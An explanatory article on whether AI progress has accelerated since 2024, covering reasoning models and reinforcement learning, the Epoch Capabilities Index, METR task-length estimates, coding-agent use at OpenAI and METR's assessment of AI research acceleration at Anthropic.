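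With this shift, a model can improve without a larger training run, as GPT-5 seems to have done. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI published neither model's training compute, so this is an inference. Extra reinforcement learning was giving better returns than a larger pretraining run, and OpenAI could apply it sooner to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary because reinforcement learning would soon need larger runs too, and GPT-6 Astra was indeed much bigger.

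### Did results speed up in September 2024?

The best-known evidence that they did comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests, or benchmarks, into one number. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 of them. A simple average would not work, because no model has taken every test and older tests become too easy. The index instead uses a curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

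expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores at once. If a were 0.1, a model 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty would score 27%, one at the same level 50%, and one 10 points above it 73%. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one connect the two, so a single scale can cover several years.

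According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute has kept growing at its earlier rate.

A separate measure also suggests faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest programming tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Understanding AI gives the limit as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for the full version of o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures imply a doubling about every six months before o1 and every three and a half months after it. But three models are too few to tell whether progress became permanently faster or jumped once or twice.

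Several things could produce a false break in the index. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and such problems are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. If the index contains many mathematics and programming tests, it will overstate the progress of reasoning models in general. Sutskever told Patel he suspects that developers also take ideas for training tasks from the benchmarks, perhaps without intending to, because they want good scores at a model's release. This would help explain why models that do very well on hard tests can still make the same programming error twice.

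Scores also don't account for price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. It also finds that the price of reaching any given score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Still, when a model writes 40 times as much to earn a higher score, part of the improvement comes from spending more, and the index doesn't adjust for that.

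The slow progress of recent non-reasoning models does not show how fast the best models would have improved without reasoning. Leading developers now put their best ideas and largest budgets into reasoning models, and non-reasoning models are often cheaper products.

The strongest objection to a boundary in September 2024 is that the faster trend may have begun earlier. According to Todd, Epoch AI believes it began in early 2024, months before the first reasoning models. Better training data or other improvements may have started it. The early 2024 date could also be imprecise, since estimated break dates in the compute record have margins of a year or more.

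Two measures show an acceleration, but both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The break in methods is much clearer, since reinforcement learning on checkable problems has become a major part of training. Results probably improved faster too, at least on such problems, but training compute shows no break.

The faster pace may not last. If reinforcement learning began at 1% of the compute used for pretraining and grew tenfold a year, it would match pretraining in two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, much as growth in the compute used to train language models slowed after they caught up with the largest systems in 2020.

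### AI that speeds up AI research

The use of AI to do AI research may also mark a new era. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These agents are programs that write and run code on their own. The top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

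In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the recent growth rate by fitting lines whose slope can change. The increase was uneven. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then little change until a steep climb from late July. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Monthly doubling cannot last long, because after another year of it the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million worth of agents a day.

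Heavy use does not mean equally fast research. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

Coding is half the work of research, so research would only double in speed even if coding took no time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and computing power may become one too. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025.

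Coding agents are becoming more independent, though unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their work in August.

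METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate its rate of progress, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

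| How METR measured the change since October 2025 | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the capability index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways to analyse the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

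METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Its much less certain guess is that AI causes about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace. Without AI's contribution, progress would still be

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times the old pace

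With the 1.4-fold estimate, the figure is about 1.1. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

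The public index provides little evidence that progress accelerated across the industry. Epoch AI described frontier progress as linear from September 2024 to November 2026, with no second increase in late 2025. A straight line fitted to scattered scores could hide a 1.4-fold change in the rate of progress halfway along, but a doubling would be harder to miss. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with a frontier that other companies had set.

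Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To meet the threshold, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

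The best-established break from past trends so far is the rise in agent use, an input that training compute does not measure. The evidence for a break in results comes mainly from one company's scores over one year. Whether a new era follows depends on whether the gains compound. Cotra notes that if they do, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But if better agents mostly produce more ideas than the available chips can test, each improvement will speed up progress less than the last.
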